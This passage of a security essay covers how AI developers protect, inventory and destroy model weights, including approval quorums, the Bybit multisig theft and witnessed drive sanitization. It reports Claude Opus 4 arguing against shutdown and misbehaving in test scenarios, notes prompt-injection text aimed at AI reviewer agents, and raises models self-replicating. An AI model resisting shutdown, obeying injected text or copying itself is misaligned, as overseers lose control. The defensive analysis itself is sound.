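| Threshold signatures | Nowhere, if the custodians generate their shares jointly |
| Release to attested hardware | In the key service (master key) and the sealed environment (data key) |

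### Choosing the quorum

The earlier example covered only availability, with each custodian independently reachable with probability 0.9. Suppose an attacker also controls each custodian with probability 0.02, again independently. Both figures are illustrative. The chance of reaching at least two of three custodians is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972. The chance that an attacker controls at least two is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.0012. The last column below gives the chance that, if one custodian is already dishonest, the attacker also controls enough of the others to meet the threshold.

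| Quorum | Available | Compromised | Compromised if one custodian is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 90% | 2% | 100% |
| 2-of-2 | 81% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 0.12% | 4% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 0.38% | 7.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.008% | 0.23% |
| 4-of-5 | 91.9% | 0.00008% | 0.003% |

Three-of-five does better than two-of-three in every column. With 50 requests a year, two-of-three would hold up one or two a year, while three-of-five would hold up about one every two years. However, three-of-five requires a third person's time on every request and two more custodians to vet.

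The last column is the relevant one for assessing insider risk. Under two-of-three, a dishonest custodian needs only one accomplice or one hijacked account, so the risk is over 30 times the figure in the previous column. Adding custodians without raising the threshold increases the risk further, as two-of-five shows.

A reasonable arrangement is to require two of three custodians for ordinary copies, which need to happen without much delay, and three of five for rebuilding a master key or changing the list of approvers. All these figures assume that custodians fail independently. A fault that affects every custodian at once, such as a tampered approval page, would make the true risk much higher.

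### How one person gets the power back

An administrator who can edit the approver list can bypass the approval system without breaking its cryptography. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over a developer's main cloud account, finds the encrypted weights, looks up which key protects them, and edits the key service's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. To prevent this, the service should accept a new policy or approver list only when a quorum of the current approvers has signed it.

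The cloud company's staff may have the same power over a key-management service that runs on its machines. A developer can run the service on its own hardware instead, but building it securely is difficult. RAND's security levels 4 and 5 go further and require that the key be created inside the trusted execution environment and never leave it.

Training usually leaves unencrypted weights on the training machines. If the company keeps them there, a thief can copy them without going through the approval system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying these readable copies as soon as the encrypted version is in place. Readable snapshots and backups need to be destroyed too, because a backup tool with standing access can read the weights without anyone's approval.

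**Forced code changes.** Even if a company has removed the "force submit" button, as RAND requires, an engineer may still be able to log in to a server and replace the approval program by hand. The server should run only programs that the company's build system has signed, and no single engineer should control the build system. RAND's level 3 adds a check after the fact. The company keeps a protected reference copy of all software that matters to the weights' security and frequently compares it with what the servers are running.

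The approval system should link every account to one employee and count employees, because one person may control several accounts. Administrators often have an ordinary account and a privileged one, and a system that counts accounts would accept both as a pair. An engineer may also control an automated account that runs scripts, or persuade the help desk to reset a colleague's login. Key shares need the same care, because a custodian who looks after an absent colleague's smart card may be holding two shares of a two-of-three key.

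### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, although no single employee could move the money. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the funds in a wallet that was made by the company Safe and required several people to sign each transaction. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) found valid signatures from three of the six signers on the transaction that enabled the theft. The signatures belonged to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives, according to a New York Times account in the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

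The attackers started at Safe, where a developer downloaded a malicious project on February 4, and they took over the developer's laptop. They stole session tokens for Safe's cloud account, which got them past multifactor authentication, according to a statement by Safe in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Safe described the developer as one of very few employees with higher access. Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by a security company, adds that the attackers tried and failed to register their own authentication device on the developer's account.

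With that access, the attackers changed the web page on which Safe's customers review transactions. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) examines the altered code, which behaved normally for every customer except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the page replaced it with a different transaction just before sending it to the signing device. After the device signed, the page restored the original details, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

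The substituted transaction changed one stored address, which determined the program that controlled the wallet, but did not send any money itself. The change gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they emptied it within 13 Ethereum blocks, or in under three minutes.

The signers had a second chance to catch the swap on their signing devices, which received the real transaction. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved it without checking the full details there. Careful reading might not have helped much. Rivas and colleagues, who inferred what the devices showed, think the signers saw long strings of characters much like those of a normal transfer. One field gave the type of operation, which was unusual, but Bybit had legitimately approved a similar operation in January.

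Because all three people relied on the same page, they provided only one check. The Block quotes an expert who saw the same pattern in two thefts from 2024. In one, the crypto firm Radiant lost $50 million when malicious transactions went through while its developers' laptops displayed a normal screen.

The lesson carries over well to model weights, because an approver anywhere relies on a screen. A developer's approval page may have a dozen maintainers who are not custodians, and any one of them who can change it alone can deceive every approver. Changes to the page need two people for that reason. Rivas and colleagues also draw lessons about the design:

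- **Readable signing devices.** The approver's device should decode the command itself and show it in words. This is easier for weights than for Bybit's wallet, which could run almost any instruction, because a copy command has only a few fields.
- **A narrower system.** A wallet that could only make simple transfers would have had no command for replacing its own program. An approval service for weights likewise needs no general "run this" command.
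- **An independent policy check.** A separate service could have compared the transaction with fixed rules before it went through. For weights, the service would reject any destination outside a list of approved sites, however many signatures the command had.

Safe has since added a check that each signature matches the transaction on its server. This check would have stopped the Bybit attack as the thieves carried it out, because the first signature already failed to match. But Rivas and colleagues point out that attackers who controlled the page could have displayed whatever they liked. The attackers could have stored the malicious transaction on the server and hidden it from the signers.

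### Designing emergency access

In its dual authorization control, NIST warns about urgent situations but doesn't explain how to design for them. A company can start by keeping the list of emergencies short. Under the arrangement described earlier, one person can already stop a transfer or revoke a permission, so emergency access only has to cover actions that increase access to the weights, such as decrypting them to restore a failed service. Copying a model to a new site can wait until morning, so it needs no emergency route.

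The company should also try harder to find a second person before proceeding without one. With a two-of-three rule and the probabilities above, 2.8% of requests fail to reach a quorum. With ten real emergencies a year, that is about one failure every three and a half years, compared with about one every twelve years under a three-of-five rule. A company that uses emergency access every month probably has too few custodians or is using that access for convenience.

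If no second person answers, the engineer on call could open a sealed credential that works once, on named machines, for perhaps an hour. Opening it would immediately alert all the custodians, the security team and an executive outside the engineer's reporting line, through a system the engineer cannot switch off. If the emergency allows, the credential would become active only after 15 minutes, during which any custodian could cancel it. An attacker would then have to keep every custodian from seeing the alert, which is harder than finding a moment when nobody is available to approve.

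The credential should authorize the key service to release the data key to an attested machine, so that the engineer can restart the model without ever holding the key. It should not allow anyone to change the approver list, edit the log or export the weights. Otherwise, anyone who stole this one credential could get everything that the normal system protects.

Within a working day, someone who was not involved should compare the log with the engineer's explanation and decide whether the emergency was real. The company then replaces the credential and any key that a person could have seen. The review cannot recover stolen weights, so the limits on the credential matter more. The review mainly deters staff from using the emergency route as a shortcut.

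### When AI agents make or review requests

An AI agent that asks for access usually acts for someone. If an engineer approves a request filed by their own agent, one person has controlled both the request and the approval. The system should record whose instructions the agent is following and count the agent and that person as one party. Two agents controlled by the same engineer should also count as one party.

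Agents can also file far more requests than people can read, and they can easily write plausible reasons for them. Limiting the number of requests per agent reduces the volume. The approver should rely less on the stated reason and more on the exact command. Each permission should cover only one task, so that the agent doesn't build up access over a long project.

An agent reviewing commands can check every field of every command without getting tired, and it may notice a changed destination that a person would miss. But an attacker can include text in a request to try to manipulate the agent. Thiergart and colleagues list malicious code designed to fool AI reviewers among the threats to a level 5 system. The same trick may also work on every agent built on the same model. These are further reasons not to count an agent as one of the two approvers, though it can safely block a request or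 send it to a person.

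## Deciding to destroy a model and finding every copy

An approval system controls the copies that people request. Training, testing and hosting have usually created many more, most of them automatically, by the time a developer considers destroying a model. The developer has to decide whether to destroy it and, if so, find every copy.

### When destruction comes up

A developer may destroy a model after concluding that it cannot protect the weights well enough for the danger they pose. A regulator or court may also order a deletion. In either case, the developer may have to delete every copy it has. When a hosting contract ends, the host has to delete its copies, but the developer keeps its own.

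Clearing out old test models is more routine, but some of them are riskier than the released model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company planned to test versions of its models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, because it assumed that thieves might take the weights and remove the safeguards. A thief who stole one of those test versions would have no safeguards to remove. Customers don't depend on these versions, so there is little reason to keep them once nobody needs to repeat the tests.

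### Anthropic's promise to delete weights

In version 2.2, Anthropic also explicitly promised to delete weights as a last resort. The promise applied to a model that required the ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against misuse and against theft by attackers such as criminal groups, if Anthropic could not put those protections in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could then approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. For security, the example was storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. Anthropic would delete the weights only if interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk, and it expected to need such steps rarely.

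The two executives had to share their interim plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The policy did not specify who would order a deletion, who would carry it out or who would check that no copies remained. It also treated deletion the same way as withdrawing a model from customers, although only a withdrawn model could return once the protections were ready.

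Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, omits the promise, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, does not restore it. The policy's changelog doesn't mention the removal. Anthropic's general argument for the rewrite is that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. That is a reason not to promise a pause, but it doesn't justify keeping a file that the developer cannot protect.

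GovAI, an AI governance research group, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It also worried that other companies would use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The first point may well apply to deletion, since a company would be under great pressure not to destroy its best product. But without a promise to delete, outsiders have no stated point at which they could expect Anthropic to give up a model it cannot secure.

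### What the FTC has ordered companies to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models because of how the companies obtained the training data. Everalbum ran a photo app called Ever and used its customers' face data to develop models. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with that data. "In part" is broad enough to include a later model fine-tuned from an earlier one. Everalbum also had to destroy face embeddings, lists of numbers that describe a face, unless the user had agreed to their creation.

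The company certified the deletion itself, in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It had to keep all the records needed to show it had complied, produce them within ten days if the FTC asked, and let the FTC interview willing staff. The order did not require a list of the models, a particular method of erasure or an outside witness.

The public can verify very little of this. Everalbum, which renamed itself Paravision in 2021, filed a compliance report in May 2022 that only its chief executive swore to. The report's only sentence on the deletion says that the company had submitted its statements on time. The report attaches more than 30 forms in which employees acknowledge receiving the order, but not the statements themselves. The FTC may have seen more, but the report doesn't show which models existed, how many copies there were or how they were erased.

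WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to similar terms over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. A court approved that order on March 3, 2022, according to the FTC. A law firm's summary, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022), quotes the same 90-day deadline and sworn statement. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty. A legal commentary on JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms the order would affect, or whether there were any. In December 2023 the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its stores. Rite Aid had to delete algorithms built with the images and tell third parties to delete their copies.

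These cases are a poor guide to destroying a dangerous model. The orders stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had, so a copy forgotten on an old backup tape does little harm if nobody uses it. With dangerous weights, a forgotten copy is the main risk. The threat of a perjury charge discourages executives from lying, but an executive who honestly believes every copy is gone can still be wrong.

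### Reasons to keep a model

The law may forbid destroying a model, because companies generally have to preserve evidence for pending lawsuits. The Everalbum order let the company keep whatever the law required if it described the material and the legal reason in its sworn statement. Once the legal duty ended, the company had 30 days to confirm that it had destroyed what it had kept. In a lawsuit over what a model told someone, the weights may be the best evidence, because nobody can rerun a deleted model to see how it would have answered. A company that wanted to get rid of such evidence could call the deletion a safety measure.

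Destroying a model also prevents researchers from using it to study how behavior changes from one generation to the next. After an incident, investigators may need the exact weights to reproduce what happened.

A developer could destroy a model's weights by mistake or because of a forged order. A saboteur who cannot steal the weights may also be able to fake a test result that persuades the developer to destroy them.

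In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research, users who value a particular model and, most speculatively, the possibility that models have interests of their own. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

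Its remaining reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it misbehaved when it had no other option. A model that expects its developer to keep its weights may have less reason to resist. This is plausible, but the announcement gives no evidence that the promise changes how models behave. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) argues that retiring models from service already does damage, but also reports that newer models object much less than older ones. If Starlight is right, deletion would presumably be worse.

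Between November 4, 2025 and February 24, 2026, two of Anthropic's promises could have conflicted. Under its safety policy, Anthropic would delete the weights of a model it could not secure, but its preservation promise made no exception for such a model. Neither document said which promise took priority. Anthropic then removed the deletion clause, which left only the promise to keep the weights.

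The preservation promise still allows a lot of deletion. It doesn't cover test versions that never saw significant use, and a developer can honor it by keeping one copy of each model and destroying the other 39. Retiring a model also doesn't necessarily mean deleting it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

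### Sealing one copy instead

A developer can keep a model without using it. It stores one encrypted copy, or two at different sites, on drives with no network connection. It then splits the key among custodians, some of them outside the company, and destroys every other copy. If the developer later decides to destroy the model, it can still use cryptographic erasure.

Nobody needs a sealed model at short notice, so the quorum can be larger than for daily work, even if waiting for a fourth custodian takes a week. However, a larger quorum leaves less room for permanently lost shares. Suppose each of five custodians has a one-in-ten chance of losing their share over ten years, independently of the others. A four-of-five rule fails if two or more shares are lost, which has a probability of about 8%. A three-of-five rule fails only if three or more are lost, which has a probability of about 0.9%.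 Checking the shares every year and replacing lost ones while a quorum remains would reduce both figures, so a developer could then choose the stricter rule.

Sealing has drawbacks. The company must keep vetting custodians and guarding drives that earn it nothing, and new owners might reopen the model for reasons the original custodians would have refused. Sealing also wouldn't satisfy an order like the one against Everalbum unless some other legal duty required the company to keep the model. The company would still have to search for every other copy, because a sealed copy offers no protection while a readable one sits in a researcher's folder.

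Sealing is the better default when a developer fears theft of a model it has released or relied on. Sealing removes most of the danger and can be reversed if the fear proves mistaken. Destruction makes more sense for surplus copies and for test versions without safeguards. It is also the right choice if the developer doubts it can protect even a sealed copy, or if the law requires it.

### Who should decide

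No one should decide alone to destroy a model, because everyone close to the decision has some interest in it. The head of a product would lose revenue, a security chief would have one less thing to guard, and a lawyer may be glad to see an embarrassing model disappear. For the last copy of an important model, the executive responsible for safety could propose destruction and the board could approve it. Before the vote, a lawyer would confirm in writing that no duty to keep evidence applies, and the security team would explain why sealing the model is not enough. Deleting an old test version needs only the two approvers who handle other sensitive actions.

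The decision rarely has to be quick. If a model is in immediate danger of theft, one person on call can cut off access to it, and the custodians can seal a copy the same day. The board then has weeks to decide, which gives it time to find out whether the warning was forged or mistaken.

The people who decide to destroy a model should not carry out the destruction. Someone who did both could word the order to leave out a copy they meant to keep, or erase the records of their own project along with the model. When the roles are separate, the order has to be clear enough for someone else to follow, and a technician can refuse if the file doesn't match the fingerprint in the order. The technicians should not choose what counts as a copy, because that would let them set their own workload.

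For the same reason, if a developer uses AI agents to search its storage, the agents should not run on the model it plans to destroy.

### What counts as a copy

The order first has to define what to destroy. If the developer is destroying a model because of a dangerous ability, it should destroy everything else that has the ability, including versions with other names. A checkpoint from the last week of training may be almost as capable as the finished model, while one from the first day may be harmless. It is safer to include any version that nobody has tested.

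| Kind of copy | Where to look | Why people miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Training cluster, archive storage | There may be hundreds |
| Optimizer states | Beside the checkpoints | They look like leftovers from training |
| Compressed versions | Serving machines, researchers' computers | They are much smaller than the original |
| Fine-tuned versions | Research folders, customers' projects | They have new names and owners |
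| Shards | Spread over many machines | No single file is a whole model |
| Caches | Local disks of serving machines | Software creates them unasked |
| Backups and snapshots | Backup service, second site, tapes | They outlive the original file |
| Partners' copies | Cloud hosts, outside evaluators | The developer can't search the machines |

**Optimizer states.** An optimizer is the program that adjusts the weights during training, and its state is the data it needs to resume after an interruption. Many large training runs use 16-bit weights for most of the arithmetic and keep a more precise 32-bit copy in the optimizer state. For a model with a trillion weights, the 16-bit file takes up 2 terabytes. The optimizer state takes up 12 terabytes, with 4 for the 32-bit copy and 8 for running averages. Deleting only the 16-bit file would therefore leave a more precise copy of the weights in the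 optimizer state.

**Compressed and fine-tuned versions.** Storing each weight in 4 bits would shrink the same model to half a terabyte, often with little loss of ability. Compression and fine-tuning both change the file's hash, so a search for the original's hash finds only exact duplicates. A developer can store a fine-tuned version as a complete model, which also has to be destroyed, or as a small file of adjustments that becomes useless once every copy of the original is gone.

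The list of copies should include incomplete sets of shards, the pieces into which large models are usually split. If one site is missing only shard 3 of eight and another is missing only shard 5, neither can run the model, but someone with access to both can assemble a complete copy.

A developer doesn't control every partner service that offers its model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates for the platforms Anthropic operates, but Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own schedules. Requests to a retired model fail, but that doesn't show that anyone has erased the weights. The developer's contract with each partner should require the partner to list its copies, including backups, and confirm their destruction by a fixed date. Evaluators need the same terms if they received the weights, but not if they tested the model through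 the developer's own service.

### Building the list

A team can build the inventory in this order:

1. Stop new copies, including scheduled backups, and stop any automatic deletion of logs, since the logs show where the weights have been.
2. Draw a family tree that starts from the training run and shows every version that people made from it.
3. Collect the approvals for past copies, the contracts with partners and the key service's log. Each machine that received a data key has probably held readable weights.
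4. Search storage for large files whatever their names, and compare the results with the records.
5. Ask researchers about private copies, and promise not to punish anyone who reports one promptly.
6. Have two people from different teams sign the list before any destruction begins.

Each entry needs the copy's location, format, fingerprint and encryption key, and the name of the person who will deal with it. The search may also turn up decoys. In 2024 Anthropic planned to use fake model weights to catch intruders. Someone on the search team has to know which files are fake. Otherwise the team will waste time on them or, worse, dismiss a real copy as a decoy.

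A second team can estimate how many copies the first one missed. Suppose team A finds 36 copies and team B, working separately, finds 35, with 32 on both lists. Together they have found 39 different copies. Team A found 32 of team B's 35 copies, or 91%. If it found the same share of all copies, the total is 36 ÷ 0.914, or about 39.4, so probably no more than one copy is still missing. If the lists had only 28 copies in common, the teams would have found 43 of an estimated 45 copies, leaving two missing.

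The estimate works only if the teams search in different ways. Two teams that rely on the same log will miss the same copies, agree almost perfectly and wrongly conclude that the list is complete. One team should start from records and the other from the machines. Even then, both may miss a drive that an insider took home.

### The odds with 40 copies

Suppose 40 copies exist and the developer finds and erases each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If the probability for each copy is 0.999, that chance rises to about 96%. To reach 99%, the developer's chance of missing any given copy could be no more than about 1 in 4,000.

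| Copies | 0.99 per copy | 0.999 per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 40 | 67% | 96% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

Making fewer copies helps a great deal. A developer with 10 copies and ordinary care does nearly as well at finding them all as one with 40 copies and ten times the care.

Each probability covers both finding a copy and erasing it. If the team has a 99% chance of finding each copy, the chance of destroying them all is 67% even with flawless erasure, so better erasure methods cannot make up for an incomplete list of copies.

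In practice, some copies are much harder to find than others. Suppose 35 copies are in the company's data centers, each with a 0.999 chance of being found and destroyed, and five are with researchers and evaluators, each with a 0.9 chance. The chance that none survives falls to 57%, almost entirely because of those five. Raising the chance for each of the five to 0.99 would bring the overall chance up to 92%. Searchers should therefore spend most of their time on the few copies outside the main systems.

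Cryptographic erasure improves the odds because destroying the key makes encrypted copies unreadable without anyone having to find them. Suppose 34 of the 40 copies have only ever existed in encrypted form under a single key, and the developer destroys every copy of that key with probability 0.999. If it finds and erases each of the other six with probability 0.99, the overall chance of success is 94%.

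The assumption of independence can be wrong in either direction. If the 40 copies sit in eight storage systems with five in each, and the team misses a whole system 1% of the time, the chance of complete success rises to 92%, but missing one system leaves five copies behind. These probabilities are illustrative because no AI developer has published a measured rate, and the developer can only guess how many copies exist. The calculations are more useful for deciding where to look next than for certifying that a model is gone.

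### Copies out of reach

A developer cannot destroy copies that someone has stolen or that others downloaded after it published the weights. If the developer knows of a theft, destroying its own last copy may do harm, because it could no longer use that copy to study what the stolen one can do and to test defenses against it. Sealing the copy is then the better choice.

Deleting a model does not affect models that other people have trained on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic says it has reduced the rate of illicit distillation of its models by more than 90%, but some still occurs. The developer's staff can also rebuild a similar model if they keep the training data and code, although they would have to pay for the training again.

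A model might also make unrecorded copies of itself. Experiments at Anthropic suggest that small models may be able to replicate themselves on household devices such as Android TVs within months. The largest models would not fit on a television, but a developer destroying a model that can replicate itself should search its own storage and check its network logs for unexplained transfers.

The final record should therefore include only what the search can support. It can list the copies the developer found and destroyed, the systems the teams searched, and any copies known to be elsewhere. It should not include a statement that the model no longer exists, because no one can check that.

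## Destroying weights in front of witnesses

Once two teams have signed the list of copies, technicians can start destroying the copies. The best method for each one depends on the kind of drive that holds it and on whether that drive ever held the weights unencrypted. The witness has to understand the method too, because a failed erasure can look exactly like a successful one.

NIST revised its guidance on erasing drives in 2025. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, sort the methods into three levels:

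- *Clear* protects against someone who reads the drive through its normal connection.
- *Purge* protects against a state-of-the-art laboratory and may leave the drive reusable.
- *Destroy* protects against the same laboratory and leaves a drive that can no longer store data.

NIST released the final version of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* in September 2025. According to NIST's announcement, it leaves most technical details to other standards, including those of the National Security Agency (NSA). NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) covers devices that the agency's staff and contractors discard, some of which have held top-secret data, and accepts fewer sanitization methods than NIST does.

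| Method | NIST level | In NSA's manual for solid-state drives? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overwriting | Clear | No | Misses areas that the computer cannot address |
| The drive's sanitize command | Purge | No | Depends on the manufacturer's software |
| Cryptographic erasure | Purge | No | Fails if a copy of the key survives |
| Disintegration into tiny particles | Destroy | Yes | Large fragments may still hold data |
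| Burning above 500°C | Destroy | Yes | Usually means moving the drives to a furnace |

### Why solid-state drives keep old data

A magnetic hard drive usually writes new data over the old data in the same place. The flash memory in a solid-state drive cannot do this, because it can write only to an empty page and erase only a whole block of pages at once. When a computer overwrites page 7, the drive's controller writes the new data to an empty page, say page 93, and changes its map so that requests for page 7 go to page 93. The old data stays where it was until the controller erases that block, which may be much later.

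The controller also spreads writes across the chips so that the chips wear evenly, and it keeps spare capacity for this. In an example from Chandramouli and Hibbard, a drive has 1,024 GB of flash, but only 900 GB is available to the user, so a program that overwrites every address can't reach all the flash. On a 30-terabyte server drive with the same proportions, the spare area would be about 4 terabytes, enough for two copies of a trillion-weight model in 16-bit form.

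For the 2011 paper *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, filled drives with recognizable patterns and tried to erase them. They then took the drives apart and read the chips directly to measure how much data survived. Overwriting a whole drive twice usually worked, but on one drive about 1% of the data survived 20 passes. Erasing a single file was far less reliable, and every method they tried left at least 4% of the file's contents on the solid-state drives.

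Those drives are obsolete, but flash still works the same way, and Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that overwriting it may not remove all the data. They also tell organizations to give up the old practice of overwriting hard drives many times, in some cases 39, because the extra passes add very little protection. Overwriting a weight file on a flash drive is useful only as a stopgap before a stronger method.

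### Asking the drive to erase itself

Many drives have a sanitize command, which makes the controller erase the flash directly, including areas that the computer cannot address. The drive then reports whether the command succeeded, but only the manufacturer knows exactly what the controller did.

Wei's team also tested built-in erase commands. Eight of their 12 drives reported supporting one, but one of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Of the other seven, only four erased reliably. Two failed under some conditions but reported the failure correctly. The last reported success with all its data intact, so a witness who relied on the status message would have signed off on the erasure.

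*Self-encrypting deception* (2019), by Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University, found similar problems with encryption built into drives. They reverse-engineered the firmware of several popular solid-state drives and could read the data on some without the owner's password. On one model, an old, unprotected version of the encryption key could survive a password change because the controller managed the flash holding the key like any other flash, so a drive can fail to erase its key for the same reason it can fail to erase a file.

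Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend asking manufacturers which areas a command misses and how the drive handles errors. In their sample answer from a fictional manufacturer, a drive that finds a defect where it stores a key tries to rewrite the spot, carries on, and can still report success.

### Destroying the key instead

Cryptographic erasure takes a fraction of a second however large the drive is. For weights in a cloud provider's storage it may be the only strong method available, since the developer cannot get at the physical drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard attach conditions:

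- The organization encrypted all the data before storing it.
- It can erase every copy of the key, including backups and copies held by third parties.
- If a second key encrypts the first, it can erase that second key wherever it is.

Developers are most likely to fail the first condition. If a training cluster writes readable checkpoints for three months before the company turns on encryption, fragments of those files may remain in the spare flash. Destroying the key makes only the newer, encrypted files unreadable. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule out the method for such a drive unless someone sanitized it before the encryption began. They also rule it out when nobody knows the drive's history. A developer should therefore physically destroy the drives from its training machines.

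Weights are also stored in the memory of the machines that run the model. Most of this memory, including the fast memory on AI chips, is DRAM, which loses its contents without power. NSA considers DRAM sanitized within 60 minutes of removing all power, including any backup batteries. Some other kinds of memory keep their contents without power, so technicians should ask the manufacturer for a list of every memory chip in the machine.

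### Destroying the drive

NSA's manual gives two methods for destroying flash drives, burning above 500°C and disintegration in an NSA-approved machine. To qualify under NSA (2020), a disintegrator must leave no particle with an edge longer than 2 millimeters and process at least 100 assorted devices an hour.

Hard drives need more care because different types look alike. To destroy an ordinary hard drive, a technician erases it with a strong magnetic field and then bends the platters. The field does not reliably erase flash memory, which some hard drives made for businesses since 2012 also contain. Some made since 2020 use a laser to help write data, and NSA currently accepts only burning them above 670°C. A technician who identifies drives by shape may use the wrong method without noticing. NSA tells staff to check the manufacturer and model number.

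The two authorities' advice on shredding is hard to reconcile. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because drives now store data so densely. Recent flash chips store more than 20 gigabits per square millimeter, so an intact fragment 2 millimeters on a side could hold 10 gigabytes. Reading a broken chip would be very hard, and 10 gigabytes is a small part of a large model, but a fragment that size could hold a small model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

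It makes sense to combine methods for dangerous weights. Erasing the key makes every fragment unreadable, the sanitize command removes the data in case a copy of the key survives, and disintegrating or burning the drives destroys data on any that did not carry out the command.

### Rules that call for a second person

Control MP-6(7) in NIST's catalogue, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MP-6(7) Dual Authorization*, requires two technically qualified people to carry out the sanitization of whichever media an organization chooses to cover. The requirement is meant to catch errors and to prevent false claims that the sanitization took place. It is closer to two-person integrity than to a pair of approvals, so a manager who only signs a form afterwards does not satisfy it.

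According to myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, two qualified people must carry out any deletion of the backups an organization selects. This control mainly protects against losing data the organization still needs. It is also optional. Open Security Architecture does not assign it to any of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of different sensitivity, but assigns the control on encrypting backups to two.

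A policy that NSA (2017) issued and revised in 2019 was less strict about independence. It required three people to authorize a sanitization: the requester's supervisor, a security officer and the system's owner. At least two named people then had to verify the result, but one of them could be the person who did the work. The agency replaced this version in 2023. A developer that copied the 2019 rule could have only one independent person verifying the destruction.

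The level 5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains no media-protection controls, while the US government's FedRAMP page *Media Protection (MP)* lists 20 controls and enhancements. The draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and the finished standard is to build on government baselines. Developers shouldn't wait for the finished standard, because the draft already requires encrypted drives for large transfers of weights, and somebody has to erase each drive afterwards.

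### One model, 24 drives and one master key

Suppose a developer has decided to destroy a test model that it never released. Twenty-four solid-state drives in one data center hold encrypted copies, and none has ever held readable weights. One master key encrypts the data keys for all 24 drives. Two hardware security modules hold the master key, and five custodians hold backup shares of it on smart cards. Any three shares can rebuild the key.

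The operator destroys the weights. The witness comes from another reporting line, knows the procedure well enough to run it, and handles only their own checking equipment. Either person can stop the process, but only the person who approved the destruction can restart it.

| Step | Operator | Witness | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze access | Revokes all permissions, pauses backups, powers off servers that loaded the model | Retries a request that worked the day before; notes when each server lost power | The request works, or a server is still on |
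| 2. Reconcile the inventory | Compares the signed list of copies with the storage system and key log | Repeats the comparison from a separate export of the logs | A copy appears in one place and not the other |
| 3. Match serial numbers | Collects the drives and reads out each number | Compares the label, the number the drive reports and the list; checks the fingerprint of the weights | A drive is missing, extra or mismatched |
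| 4. Destroy the keys | Erases the master key from both modules and their backups, then wipes the five cards | Sees a test decryption work before and fail after | Another model needs the key, or three or more shares are missing |
| 5. Sanitize | Runs the sanitize command on every drive | Reads each drive's status directly | A drive reports an error or does not respond |
| 6. Attempt recovery | Hands over the drives that the witness picks | Watches a specialist search the chips for known data | The specialist finds any |
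| 7. Shred | Feeds in the drives, cards and tested chips | Counts them in and measures the largest particles | The count is wrong or a particle is too big |
| 8. Sign | Completes the record | Adds anything that went wrong, then signs | A field is blank or someone has altered an entry |

**Steps 1 to 3.** The freeze has to come first because a backup program could otherwise make a 25th copy during the count. The operator and witness then wait an hour for the servers' memory to clear. A discrepancy in step 2 will usually be a clerical error, but it could also be a stolen drive, so nobody should correct the list on the spot to make the numbers agree.

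NSA tells staff to remove labels that show a device's previous use or classification before destroying it. If the device holds model weights, the witness has to finish matching the serial numbers before anyone removes a label. The witness compares the printed serial number with the one read electronically from the drive, because a label is easy to move to another drive.

Matching the numbers shows that these are the listed drives. To check that the drives contain the model, the witness can have an attested machine decrypt each copy inside sealed memory and output only the fingerprint of the weights. The witness then compares this fingerprint with the one in the destruction order. Reading a 2-terabyte copy at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, so reading 24 drives one after another takes nearly seven hours. Several machines can work in parallel. The operator then powers those machines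 off too and waits another hour, because they have held the data keys.

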